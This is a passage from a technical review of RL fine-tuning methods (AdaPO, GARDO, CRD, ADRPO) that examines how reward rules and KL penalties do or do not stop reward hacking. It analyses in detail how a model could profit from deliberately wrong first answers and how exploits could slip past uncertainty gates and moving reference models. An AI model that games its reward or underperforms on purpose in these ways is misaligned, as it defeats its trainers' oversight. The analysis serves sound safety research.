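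For a mistake to earn more reward, the model must also be likely to correct it. At P = 0.875, a model that always keeps its right answers earns a higher average reward by erring only if it corrects more than about 80% of its mistakes. Just above the threshold, at P = 0.625, it must correct about 98%. Most genuine mistakes don't meet this condition, because multimodal models rarely correct themselves before training. A deliberate mistake could easily meet it, because the model can work out the right answer before submitting a wrong one, as it did in the example from Ding and colleagues.

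Some of ARM's other terms discourage mistakes. A right first answer followed by a wrong second one earns P more than two wrong answers, so the model has a reason to get the first answer right even when it expects the second to fail. But this reason disappears as second answers improve, which is when the incentive to make deliberate mistakes appears.

### Standardisation turns ARM into a switch

ARM adjusts the rewards gradually, but when a group has only two reward levels, standardisation removes the effect of the size of the gap between them. The table shows the result when half the answers are right.

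| Wrong first answers | P | R(0→1) − R(1→1) | Advantage of a corrected mistake | Advantage of a kept right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | −0.95 | −2.65 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.20 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.05 | 0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.55 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

A fifth mistake in the group raises the advantage of a mistake from −1.00 to 0.77, although the reward for a correction rises only from 0.9 to 1.025. The reward gap at seven mistakes is eleven times the gap at five, but the advantages in the two rows differ only because the groups have different numbers of mistakes. ARM therefore affects the advantages here only through the sign of the gap.

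The pushes towards and away from mistakes, averaged over all the groups the model might sample, cancel when the probability of a mistake is about 57%. If the model starts above that point and always repairs its mistakes, training drives it towards making a mistake every time, whereas if it starts below, training drives it towards answering correctly. With the signs printed in the hyperparameter table, the model would instead drift towards that point from either side and get about 57% of its first answers wrong on every such question.

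Chance can also flip the switch. If the model has a 50% probability of getting a question wrong, at least five of its eight first answers will be wrong in 36% of groups. Training would therefore favour kept answers in most updates on that question and corrections in many others. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold by grid search but do not report how other thresholds performed. Because P changes in steps of one eighth, any threshold from 0.5 to just below 0.625 would put the switch between four and five wrong answers out of eight.

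Failed second answers restore some of the intended gradation because their negative rewards widen the spread. An example is P = 0.875, where one first answer is right and seven are wrong.

| What happens to the seven mistakes | Advantage of a correction | Advantage of the kept answer | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| all corrected | 0.38 | −2.65 | none in the group |
| six corrected, one left wrong | 0.46 | −0.16 | −2.59 |
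| one corrected, six left wrong | 1.98 | 1.46 | −0.57 |

A single wrong second answer shrinks the kept answer's penalty from −2.65 to −0.16. The seven trajectories that start with a mistake then have an average advantage of 0.02, which leaves hardly any incentive to start wrong. Deliberate mistakes are therefore mainly a risk in groups where all the second answers are right.

### How much the KL penalty can resist

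In groups where all the second answers are right but most first answers are wrong, the rewards do not discourage the mistakes. Only the KL penalty on the first answer does, which is why Wang and colleagues raise β₁ above the threshold. SCoRe's first stage works on the same principle, but AdaPO determines when to apply it separately for each question.

But the penalty is small. With the published settings, β₁ is at most 0.009 (at P = 1), compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.1 for first answers in SCoRe's mathematics experiments. The comparison with SCoRe is rough because SCoRe scales its rewards differently. Suppose the reference model gets a question wrong 75% of the time and training raises this to 99%. The smallest KL divergence that could produce this change is 0.24, which gives a penalty of 0.0016 at β₁ = 0.0065. The advantages that push the model towards mistakes are hundreds of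 times larger.

The reference model is also a poor guide on these questions because it usually gets them wrong. The KL penalty helps keep the fine-tuned model from becoming even less accurate, but it slows the model's progress in learning to answer correctly.

The penalty also doesn't match the incentive in strength. The rule raises β₁ in proportion to the reward gap, but the size of that gap doesn't affect the advantages in these groups. At P = 0.625, mistakes already have a clear advantage over right first answers, but β₁ is only 0.0015.

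Below the threshold, the larger β₂ is meant to stop the model from repeating its first answer by keeping its second answer close to the reference model's. But the reference model usually made its answers worse when it revised them, so it is a questionable example to follow. At a coefficient of 0.008, any benefit or harm is probably small.

### A filter that may remove the incentive

Wang and colleagues filter their training data in two stages. Before training, they sample several trajectories for each question and drop the question if all are 1→1 or all are 0→0. During training, they drop groups whose advantages would all be zero, and any trajectory in which an answer reaches the length limit. This second stage may protect against deliberate mistakes more than either ARM or the KL rule does.

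The description of the zero-advantage filter is ambiguous. For this filter, it defines the reward as 1 if the second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Taken literally, this means the filter drops every group whose second answers are all right, even when ARM would reward corrected and kept answers differently. Those are the groups in which a deliberate mistake raises the reward most. Training would only use groups with at least one wrong second answer, where a deliberate mistake raises the reward much less.

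The literal filter would also prevent a second problem. If all eight second answers are wrong but one trajectory began with a right answer, ARM gives that trajectory a higher reward than the others, which standardisation turns into an advantage of 2.65. Because the advantage covers the whole trajectory, the update would reinforce changing a right answer to a wrong one. The filter would drop this group because it checks only the second answers, which are all wrong.

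If the filter instead uses the full ARM rewards, it keeps both kinds of group and drops only groups whose rewards are identical. In the worst case, all eight trajectories start with a mistake and correct it, so their rewards are equal. The KL penalty is then the only part of the objective that could pull the model back, and dropping the group removes the penalty for that group.

### Results on eight benchmarks

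Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with AdaPO, GRPO, SCoRe, supervised fine-tuning and STaR (the Self-Taught Reasoner). Supervised fine-tuning trains the model directly on the examples in the training data. STaR has the model answer and revise, then fine-tunes it on the successful revisions. Four of the eight benchmarks test mathematics with images, and the other four cover diagrams and questions from many subjects.

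Each cell gives the accuracy of the first and then the second answer, in per cent. The last row averages the eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before training | Supervised | STaR | GRPO | SCoRe | AdaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 68.2 / 60.0 | 64.8 / 53.9 | 66.5 / 62.5 | 70.6 / 71.1 | 69.4 / 70.7 | 71.0 / 74.0 |
| MathVerse | 48.6 / 47.9 | 41.1 / 41.9 | 46.6 / 46.0 | 52.3 / 51.5 | 42.1 / 44.6 | 53.2 / 55.0 |
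| MATH-Vision | 25.1 / 25.9 | 21.9 / 20.6 | 23.7 / 23.9 | 27.4 / 26.3 | 23.7 / 24.9 | 27.9 / 29.6 |
| We-Math | 62.1 / 57.8 | 55.9 / 55.6 | 61.9 / 51.1 | 68.8 / 65.7 | 60.4 / 68.0 | 69.1 / 73.4 |
| MMStar | 63.9 / 56.1 | 61.7 / 57.4 | 61.4 / 57.7 | 64.5 / 63.1 | 61.7 / 63.3 | 65.0 / 67.4 |
| AI2D | 83.9 / 71.9 | 81.3 / 76.9 | 79.5 / 75.5 | 80.5 / 80.9 | 80.6 / 79.5 | 81.6 / 85.5 |
| MMMU-Pro | 36.9 / 32.4 | 35.4 / 34.3 | 34.9 / 32.4 | 37.6 / 35.4 | 36.7 / 37.8 | 38.8 / 40.2 |
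| MMMU | 54.3 / 49.4 | 47.4 / 41.8 | 51.2 / 48.7 | 54.3 / 52.5 | 39.4 / 45.3 | 54.4 / 56.8 |
| Mean | 55.4 / 50.2 | 51.2 / 47.8 | 53.2 / 49.7 | 57.0 / 55.8 | 51.8 / 54.3 | 57.6 / 60.2 |

AdaPO has the highest accuracy in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception is the first answer on AI2D, where the untrained model scores 2.3 points higher. Some of the 15 wins are less convincing because the margins are small. For first answers, AdaPO leads by 0.1 points on MMMU, 0.3 on We-Math and 0.4 on MathVista, and its average is only 0.6 points above GRPO's. MMStar has 1,500 questions, so a score of 65% has a standard error of about 1.2 points from the choice of questions alone, more than twice AdaPO's lead there.

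The second answers are much better evidence. On these, AdaPO beats the next best method by 2.4 to 5.4 points on every benchmark, and its average is 4.4 points above GRPO's. Its second answers also score higher than its first on all eight benchmarks, by 2.6 points on average. According to Wang and colleagues, AdaPO changed right answers to wrong ones least often, while supervised fine-tuning and STaR did so at rates above 7%.

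The same pattern held for two older models, Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen2-VL-7B. AdaPO had the highest average accuracy on both first and second answers, and it was the only method whose second answers improved on its first. A three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model trained with AdaPO also scored higher than the untrained model on every benchmark, by 0.1 points on MathVerse and up to 9.5 on We-Math. That comparison uses the trained model's second answer and the untrained model's first, so the gains include the benefit of another attempt.

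None of these scores shows whether the model found its mistakes. In one published example, the model has to find the perimeter of a triangle. It first adds sides of 3, 2 and 5 centimetres, gets 10, which is not among the options, and answers that none is correct. On its second attempt, it changes the side of 5 to 3 and reaches the right answer, 8, but it justifies the change by setting two line segments equal without a valid reason.

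A second example is more troubling because the verifier counts both answers as right. Asked for the height of a cylindrical container, the model calculates 0.0288 metres, which is not among the options. It then picks 0.08 metres as the closest, which happens to be the right answer. When asked to evaluate this solution, the model repeats the calculation and makes the same choice. ARM rewards this 1→1 trajectory for keeping a right answer, although the model failed to notice that its reasoning did not lead to that answer.

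### What the ablation can separate

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of AdaPO one at a time and averaged accuracy over the eight benchmarks.

| Version | First answer | Second answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 55.4% | 50.2% | −5.2 |
| full AdaPO | 57.6% | 60.2% | +2.6 |
| without ARM | 55.1% | 53.8% | −1.3 |
| without dynamic KL | 56.2% | 58.6% | +2.4 |
| without data filtering | 54.3% | 57.5% | +3.2 |

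Removing ARM hurt second answers most, lowering their accuracy by 6.4 points. The run without ARM used only the base rewards, which gave corrections and kept answers the same reward of 1. The KL rule keeps both coefficients at 0.001 when the rewards are equal, so this run also lacked the dynamic KL penalty. If the run without dynamic KL used a fixed coefficient of 0.001, the two runs differ only in ARM, which would account for 1.1 points of first-answer accuracy and 4.8 points of second-answer accuracy. Dynamic KL would then add another 1.4 and 1.6 points, respectively. However, Wang and colleagues do not state whether they replaced the dynamic penalty with a fixed one or removed the KL penalty.

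It is also unclear which part of ARM helped, because the base rewards leave out both the changing penalties for wrong final answers and the difference between corrections and kept answers. The changing penalties could have contributed to the gain, since they give extra credit for a right first answer in groups with many failures.

The ablation lacks the most important comparison for reward hacking, which is between ARM and the unequal rewards that made first-answer accuracy collapse, with the filters and the KL penalty unchanged. It replaces ARM with equal rewards instead, so it shows that ARM teaches self-correction better than equal rewards do, but not that ARM prevents the collapse. Adding the dynamic KL penalty to the unequal rewards would test whether the penalty alone can prevent deliberate mistakes.

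First-answer accuracy was 1.4 points lower without dynamic KL, which Wang and colleagues interpret as evidence that the penalty stops the model from learning to make mistakes. The drop is consistent with this, but a drop this small in a single run could have many causes. They also did not count deliberate mistakes, for example by looking for responses that derive the right answer and submit another.

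Without data filtering, first answers were 3.3 points less accurate than with full AdaPO and 1.1 points less accurate than before training, even though ARM and dynamic KL were active. Second answers still improved by 7.3 points over the untrained model. A model that sometimes made mistakes in order to correct them would show this pattern, and that behavior would fit the literal reading of the online filter. But the pattern could equally be explained by the questions that were too easy or too hard to teach the model much, which this run also included.

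### How fair the comparison is

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, differed by up to a factor of 40 between methods. It was 5 × 10⁻⁷ for AdaPO, 2 × 10⁻⁶ for GRPO, and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for supervised fine-tuning, STaR and SCoRe. The three methods with the highest rate made first answers less accurate than before training, while the other two made them more accurate. Wang and colleagues do not report trying several rates for each method, so the results may partly reflect how well each was tuned.

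SCoRe's results suggest a problem specific to it. Its first-answer accuracy on MMMU fell from 54.3% to 39.4%, although its first stage is supposed to keep first answers close to those of the original model. In the mathematics experiments of Kumar and colleagues, SCoRe had improved first answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that staged training improves self-evaluation but worsens direct answers. The drop could just as well come from a learning rate too high for this model. On average, SCoRe raised accuracy by 2.5 points between the first and second answers, almost exactly as much as AdaPO, so AdaPO's advantage over SCoRe is that both its answers are more accurate.

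Wang and colleagues describe their GRPO baseline as sampling eight responses to each prompt and updating the model on the best one. This resembles rejection sampling more than GRPO, where all eight responses contribute. They also seem to have trained the baseline on single answers, whereas AdaPO was trained with the same self-evaluation prompt that the test uses. Some of AdaPO's lead on second answers may therefore come from training with that prompt and not from adaptive rewards. Such training was not enough by itself to beat GRPO, though, since the run with equal rewards also trained on both answers and scored below GRPO on each.

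The training data may have differed too. Wang and colleagues write that all methods used the same dataset, but they don't say whether they also applied the filters for the other methods. If not, the fairer comparison is with AdaPO without filtering, whose first answers score 2.7 points below GRPO's and whose second answers score 1.7 points above.

The AdaPO paper also has no repeated runs or error bars. It claims that AdaPO improves training stability and reduces entropy collapse, a loss of variety in the model's outputs, but it reports no entropy measurements and no AdaPO training curve to compare with those of the fixed-reward runs. This AdaPO-trained model is probably better at revising its answers than the models it was compared with, because it consistently led on second answers. The evidence that ARM and dynamic KL caused this improvement is weaker, and the evidence that they stop deliberate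 mistakes is weaker still.

### Code and later work

The preprint stated that the code would be released, but the abstract of the AAAI version omits this, and the conference's page for the paper does not link to any code. The code would settle the signs of the scaling factors and the rule for dropping groups. No one appears to have independently replicated AdaPO, and no later study seems to have compared its reward rule with the fixed rewards that caused the collapse.

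Related methods have appeared, but their papers do not test AdaPO itself. *ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also adapts the training of a multimodal model to the difficulty of each question, but does so by shaping the entropy of individual tokens. *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026) is closer in purpose, since it trains a model to answer questions and verify its answers together. It reports more accurate first attempts on five benchmarks, as well as better selection among several answers. As its title indicates, it separates the advantages for the two tasks, whereas AdaPO uses a single advantage for both answers.

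## Applying the KL penalty sample by sample

AdaPO sets its KL coefficients for each question, so all eight trajectories in a group share the same coefficients. A developer can also set the penalty separately for each response or image. This can help because a uniform penalty also holds back outputs whose rewards are accurate. In the single-digit multiplication experiment of Li and colleagues, a uniform penalty lowered the model's accuracy by 16 points. Ideally, the penalty would hold back only outputs with untrustworthy rewards, but the true reward is unknown during training, so a method needs some other sign that a reward is wrong.

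### Disagreement between rewards

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) starts from the best policy under a KL penalty. If the reference model is equally likely to produce two images, the ratio of their probabilities under this policy depends only on the difference between their proxy rewards. When the proxy ranks the pair correctly, training makes the better image more common, and the penalty only slows this down. The penalty is useful when the proxy ranks the worse image higher.

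To find such images, GARDO consults two auxiliary reward models that training does not maximise. One, Aesthetic, predicts how attractive people find a picture. The other, ImageReward, predicts which picture people would prefer for a given prompt. The rewards have different scales, so GARDO converts each score into a win rate, the share of images in the batch that score lower. An image's uncertainty is then

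U = win rate on the optimised reward − average win rate on the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose the prompt asks for a storefront with a name on its sign, and training rewards legible text. One image has clear letters but a blurred, noisy background. Its win rate is 0.95 for legibility, 0.40 on Aesthetic and 0.30 on ImageReward. The two auxiliary win rates average 0.35, so its uncertainty is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. Another image with the same legibility and auxiliary win rates of 0.90 and 0.80 has an uncertainty of 0.10. An attractive image with illegible text has a negative uncertainty, so GARDO treats it as safe. This makes sense because training already pushes the model away from images with a low reward.

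GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the most uncertain images, initially the top 10%, with a coefficient of 0.04. In a group of 24 images for one prompt, that is two or three images, so the coefficient averages about 0.004 over the group. The penalty adds a pull towards the reference model but leaves each image's advantage unchanged, so training may still reinforce a penalised image.

During training, GARDO raises the penalised share by a tenth when the batch's average uncertainty exceeds every value from the last 20 epochs, and lowers it by a tenth when the average falls below all of them. Under the published formula, however, each pair of images without a tie contributes one win to every reward, whichever image wins. Without ties, the average win rate is therefore the same for all rewards, and the average uncertainty is always zero, even when the rewards disagree. Only ties can change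 it. When many images have perfect text, for instance, none of them beats the others on legibility, so the average uncertainty falls and GARDO may penalise fewer images. In the experiments the share stayed around 10%, so if half the batch were exploiting the reward, the penalty would cover only a fifth of the bad images.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model whenever the KL loss exceeds 0.0001, and otherwise after 100 steps, so that an outdated reference model doesn't hold back progress. In addition, it multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured on the features of a vision model. A good image that nearly duplicates another therefore keeps only a small advantage. Negative advantages stay the same, so that the model isn't rewarded for bad images just because they are unusual.

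### What GARDO achieved

He et al. fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO, optimising only one reward, either GenEval or text legibility. The table shows the GenEval runs after 2,000 steps. PickScore and HPSv3, a newer version of HPS, both predict human preferences. Diversity measures how much the images for one prompt differ.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
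| none (before training) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.6 |
| fixed penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

GARDO reached the same GenEval score as training without a penalty and lost much less quality. HPSv3 fell by 2.97 points without a penalty, by 1.09 with the gate and the moving reference model, and by 0.43 once the diversity term was added. Both preference scores still ended slightly below their starting values. The GARDO paper lists Aesthetic and ImageReward among the rewards not used in training, but the gate relies on both, so HPSv3, PickScore and CLIPScore are better evidence. CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, rose from 28.2 to 29.4.

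The results for legible text were better. After 600 steps, GARDO raised text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.92 and left the HPSv3 score almost unchanged at 9.75. Training without a penalty raised accuracy to 0.93, but the HPSv3 score fell to 8.11. Without the diversity term, GARDO reached an accuracy of 0.91 and an HPSv3 score of 9.22.

The fixed penalty gave the best preference scores in the GenEval runs, but its GenEval score was lower, and a model that has learned less of the task has had less chance to exploit the reward. A test with another training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, allows a fairer comparison. With a fixed coefficient of 0.04, DiffusionNFT reached a GenEval score of 0.90 and an HPSv3 score of 10.04 after 1,200 steps. GARDO, with the same coefficient, reached 0.95 and 12.17 after 400 steps. However, diversity fell to 14.6 despite the term meant to protect it.

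GARDO also helped the generator learn to draw a number of objects that the original model rarely got right. He et al. trained the generator to draw one to nine objects, then tested it on ten. The original model drew the right number 1% of the time. Training with a fixed KL coefficient of 0.04 raised this to 9%, training without a penalty to 28%, and GARDO to 38%. The gap was smaller for eleven objects, with 18% for GARDO and 15% for training without a penalty.

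It is less clear that choosing images by disagreement made the difference. The GARDO experiments did not test the gate separately from the moving reference model, or compare it with a penalty on a random tenth of the images. The fixed-penalty GRPO runs also did not divide by the group's standard deviation, a step that GARDO's published algorithm includes. Omitting this step slightly reduced the damage even without a penalty, with HPSv3 ending at 6.91 instead of 6.73 in the GenEval runs.

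### Auxiliary rewards as a check or as objectives

GARDO already computes three rewards, so a developer could train on all of them. He et al. tried this without a KL penalty, weighting legibility at 0.8 and Aesthetic and ImageReward at 0.1 each. Legibility improved much more slowly than with GARDO.

He and colleagues report only the legibility curves for this comparison, so it does not show which approach better prevents reward hacking. Combining rewards may have produced better pictures, as it did in Hong and colleagues' experiments.

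When auxiliary rewards are used only as a check, training does not directly push the model to exploit them. But exploits that the auxiliary models also rate highly pass the gate without a penalty, so they can spread more freely than others.

### A penalty that grows with the reward

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, use the level of the reward to set the penalty. Under the optimal policy π*, an image's reward equals β·log(π*/π₀) plus a constant. The constant is unknown but the same for all images of one prompt, so it cancels when their training method, CRD, compares each image with the group's average. Training adjusts the model until the differences in β·log(π/π₀) between images match the differences in their rewards. If β is 1 and one image's standardised reward is 2 higher than another's, the model should raise the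 first image's probability relative to the second by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

In this calculation, the reference model follows the current model at a distance. A separate KL penalty ties the current model to the original generator, which stays fixed. For each image x, its coefficient is

β(x) = r(x)·β₀,

where r(x) is the image's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. A high reward therefore tightens the penalty. In the runs for legible text β₀ was 0.1, so an image with a reward of 0.9 had a coefficient of 0.09 and one with a reward of 0.2 had a coefficient of 0.02. Zhu and colleagues want the model to be free to make large corrections where the reward is low. Where it is high, they want to keep the model from drifting into loopholes late in training. The average coefficient also rises as the model improves, so the rule works partly as a schedule.

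The original generator is a useful anchor only if its pictures are good. CRD trains the current model without classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the prompt's influence on the picture. The original generator produces much worse pictures without this guidance, so CRD penalises departures from the guided version of the original.

In their ablation, Zhu and colleagues report that scaling the penalty by the reward sped up training and hardly affected image quality. They support this with reward curves and sample images but no quality scores. The speedup is unsurprising because r(x) never exceeds 1, so the scaled penalty is never stronger than the fixed one, and lowering β₀ also sped up training. A fair test would compare the scaled penalty with a fixed one of the same average strength. The ablation supports the claim that the scaling does little harm, but not that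 it reduces hacking.

The main results also leave the benefit of scaling uncertain. The table shows the results of training for legible text. Flow-GRPO is a version of GRPO for image generators, used here with a fixed KL penalty.

| Training | Text accuracy | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 0.279 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | −0.81 | 20.53 | 0.196 |
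| Flow-GRPO, fixed penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 0.282 |
| CRD | 0.92 | 0.87 | 22.40 | 0.281 |

CRD and the fixed penalty both avoided the severe hacking seen with DiffusionNFT. When trained on GenEval, Flow-GRPO with a fixed penalty reached a GenEval score of 0.95 and a PickScore of 22.37, while CRD reached 0.93 and 22.48. Zhu and colleagues claim that CRD's practical advantage is faster convergence. For GARDO, the Flow-GRPO result suggests that a fixed penalty can reach the same GenEval score with little damage, so the gate's main benefit under GRPO may be speed.

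### The opposite rule

*Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADRPO, which loosens the penalty when the reward is high. The penalty's coefficient is β₀ − A, where A is the sample's advantage, clipped to set limits. This is meant to let the model learn freely from good samples and keep it close to the original on poor ones.

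For models that answer in text, β₀ is 0.04 and A is clipped to between −0.04 and 0.04. GRPO's standardised advantages nearly always lie outside this range, so the KL coefficient is nearly always either 0 or 0.08. If only one response in a group of eight earns a reward, its advantage of 2.65 is clipped to 0.04 and its coefficient is 0. The other seven have advantages of −0.38, which are clipped to −0.04, so their coefficient is 0.08. An exploit with an above-average reward would therefore usually receive no KL penalty.

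This did not cause obvious hacking in the image experiment, which used a different measure of distance from the original model. Fan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 to maximise CLIPScore, which rose from 29.27 to 32.97. PickScore, which they did not optimise, rose from 20.81 to 22.78, and diversity stayed about the same. A method with a fixed penalty raised PickScore only to 20.97 and reduced diversity from 5.08 to 3.86. ADRPO also pushes the model away from poor images, whereas the fixed-penalty method only gives them less weight, so the penalty rule may not account for the difference. Still, the result is evidence that a high reward alone is a poor sign of hacking when the reward broadly tracks quality.

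### Which exploits the penalties catch

The storefront example shows how differently GARDO and CRD choose which images to penalise. The table assumes that GARDO's gate selects images with an uncertainty above 0.5. The coefficients in the two columns can't be used to compare the strength of the penalties, because the training algorithms differ.

| Image | Reward | Win rate, optimised | Average win rate, auxiliary | GARDO's coefficient | CRD's coefficient |
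|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear sign, good picture | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.095 |
| clear sign, blurred background | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.095 |
| clear sign, duplicated hand | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.095 |
| poor sign on a blank background, early in training | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

GARDO detects the blurred background because the auxiliary models rank that image much lower than the legibility reward does. It misses the duplicated hand if that flaw lowers none of the three rewards. This is a realistic weakness, since in tests by Hong and colleagues, HPS, another learned preference score, was barely better than chance at detecting such flaws. GARDO can also stop detecting a flaw once it becomes common, because when every image in the batch has a blurred background, the blur no longer lowers any image's win rate.

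CRD strongly penalises the picture with the duplicated hand because its reward is high, without requiring a second assessment. However, it penalises the good picture just as strongly. It can also miss an exploit that begins while rewards are low. If a blank background raises the legibility score from 0.1 to 0.3, the image may have the highest advantage in its group but a coefficient of only 0.03. The penalty grows later, when the model may already have learned to use blank backgrounds.

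Neither method corrects a flaw that the reference model already has. If the reference model often draws duplicated hands, a fine-tuned model that also draws them diverges little from it, so the KL penalty stays small whatever its coefficient.

An unusual output can also be a sign of reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a penalty for text-only models that grows as a response's internal features move away from those typical of the model before reinforcement learning. This could catch an exploit that every reward model scores highly, provided the exploit looks unfamiliar, but it could also penalise a new kind of correct solution.

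### What a moving reference model gives up

A KL penalty for diverging from a fixed reference model limits how much training can change the model in total. If the reference model also changes during training, the penalty limits only how quickly the model changes.

Each replacement of the reference model lets the reward multiply an exploit's odds again. Zhu and colleagues call this accumulated tilting. In the earlier example, a fixed penalty with β = 0.1 held the exploit to 13%. After a single replacement it would reach 96%, if training reached the optimum both times. GARDO replaces its reference model at least about 20 times in 2,000 steps. The calculation shows only the direction of the effect, because real training would not reach the optimum between replacements and GARDO leaves most images unpenalised.

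GARDO's timing could add to the problem. The method replaces its reference model when the KL loss crosses a threshold, which is when the model being trained is moving away quickly. This rule cannot distinguish learning a new skill from learning an exploit, so in both cases the current model becomes the reference and the penalty restarts from zero.

GARDO's longer run for legible text does show a slow decline in other scores. Between steps 600 and 1,400, text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51, PickScore from 22.41 to 22.31 and the GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.60. These losses are small compared with the damage from training without a penalty. In CRD's ablations, a reference model that followed the model being trained too quickly sped up training but led to plain text on flat backgrounds.

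Moving the reference model can still help, as it did in some of Ackermann and colleagues' text-only experiments. CRD combines the two approaches, using a moving reference model to learn from the rewards and the fixed original for the penalty. GARDO has no fixed reference model, so its objective does not account for the total distance from the original generator.

### Models that answer in text

He et al. and Zhu et al. tested their methods only on image generators. Fan et al. also applied ADRPO to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a multimodal model that gives text answers to questions about audio recordings. Its accuracy on the MMAU benchmark was 68.6% before training, 74.2% after GRPO and 76.0% after ADRPO. Most of the gain over GRPO came from questions about sounds, while accuracy on music questions fell slightly. Halving or doubling the limits on the advantage changed overall accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage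 points. Fan et al. rewarded correct answers and format but did not measure reward hacking in this experiment.

For models that answer questions about images, ARES varies the KL penalty within a response. Chen and colleagues set a base coefficient for each question according to its difficulty and reduce it where the model is unsure how to continue. To find these points, ARES averages the entropy of several consecutive tokens and compares the result with a threshold set by the most uncertain 5% of tokens. Adding this rule to GRPO training raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 53.4% to 54.7%.

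ARES aims to encourage exploration, and uncertainty about the next word differs from uncertainty about the reward. If a model writes a stock refusal with complete confidence, the refusal would face the full KL penalty. A wrong answer reached through hesitant reasoning would face a weaker penalty, even if a faulty verifier accepted it.

Other recent work on multimodal reasoning adjusts related parts of training. *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026) sets each token's advantage using entropy and the token's dependence on the image. *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that GRPO needs ways to raise and lower entropy, because some runs lose variety too early while others, especially multimodal ones, become unstable.

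Using GARDO's gate for text answers would require auxiliary rewards that assess the same quality as the main reward. If the gate compared correctness with format, it would penalize a correct answer in broken format even though the correctness reward was accurate. For a chart question, a developer could instead compare two judges that each check the answer against the image. But Cai and colleagues found that plausible explanations made most multimodal judges more likely to accept wrong answers. If both judges accept the same wrong answer, the gate detects no disagreement and applies no penalty.
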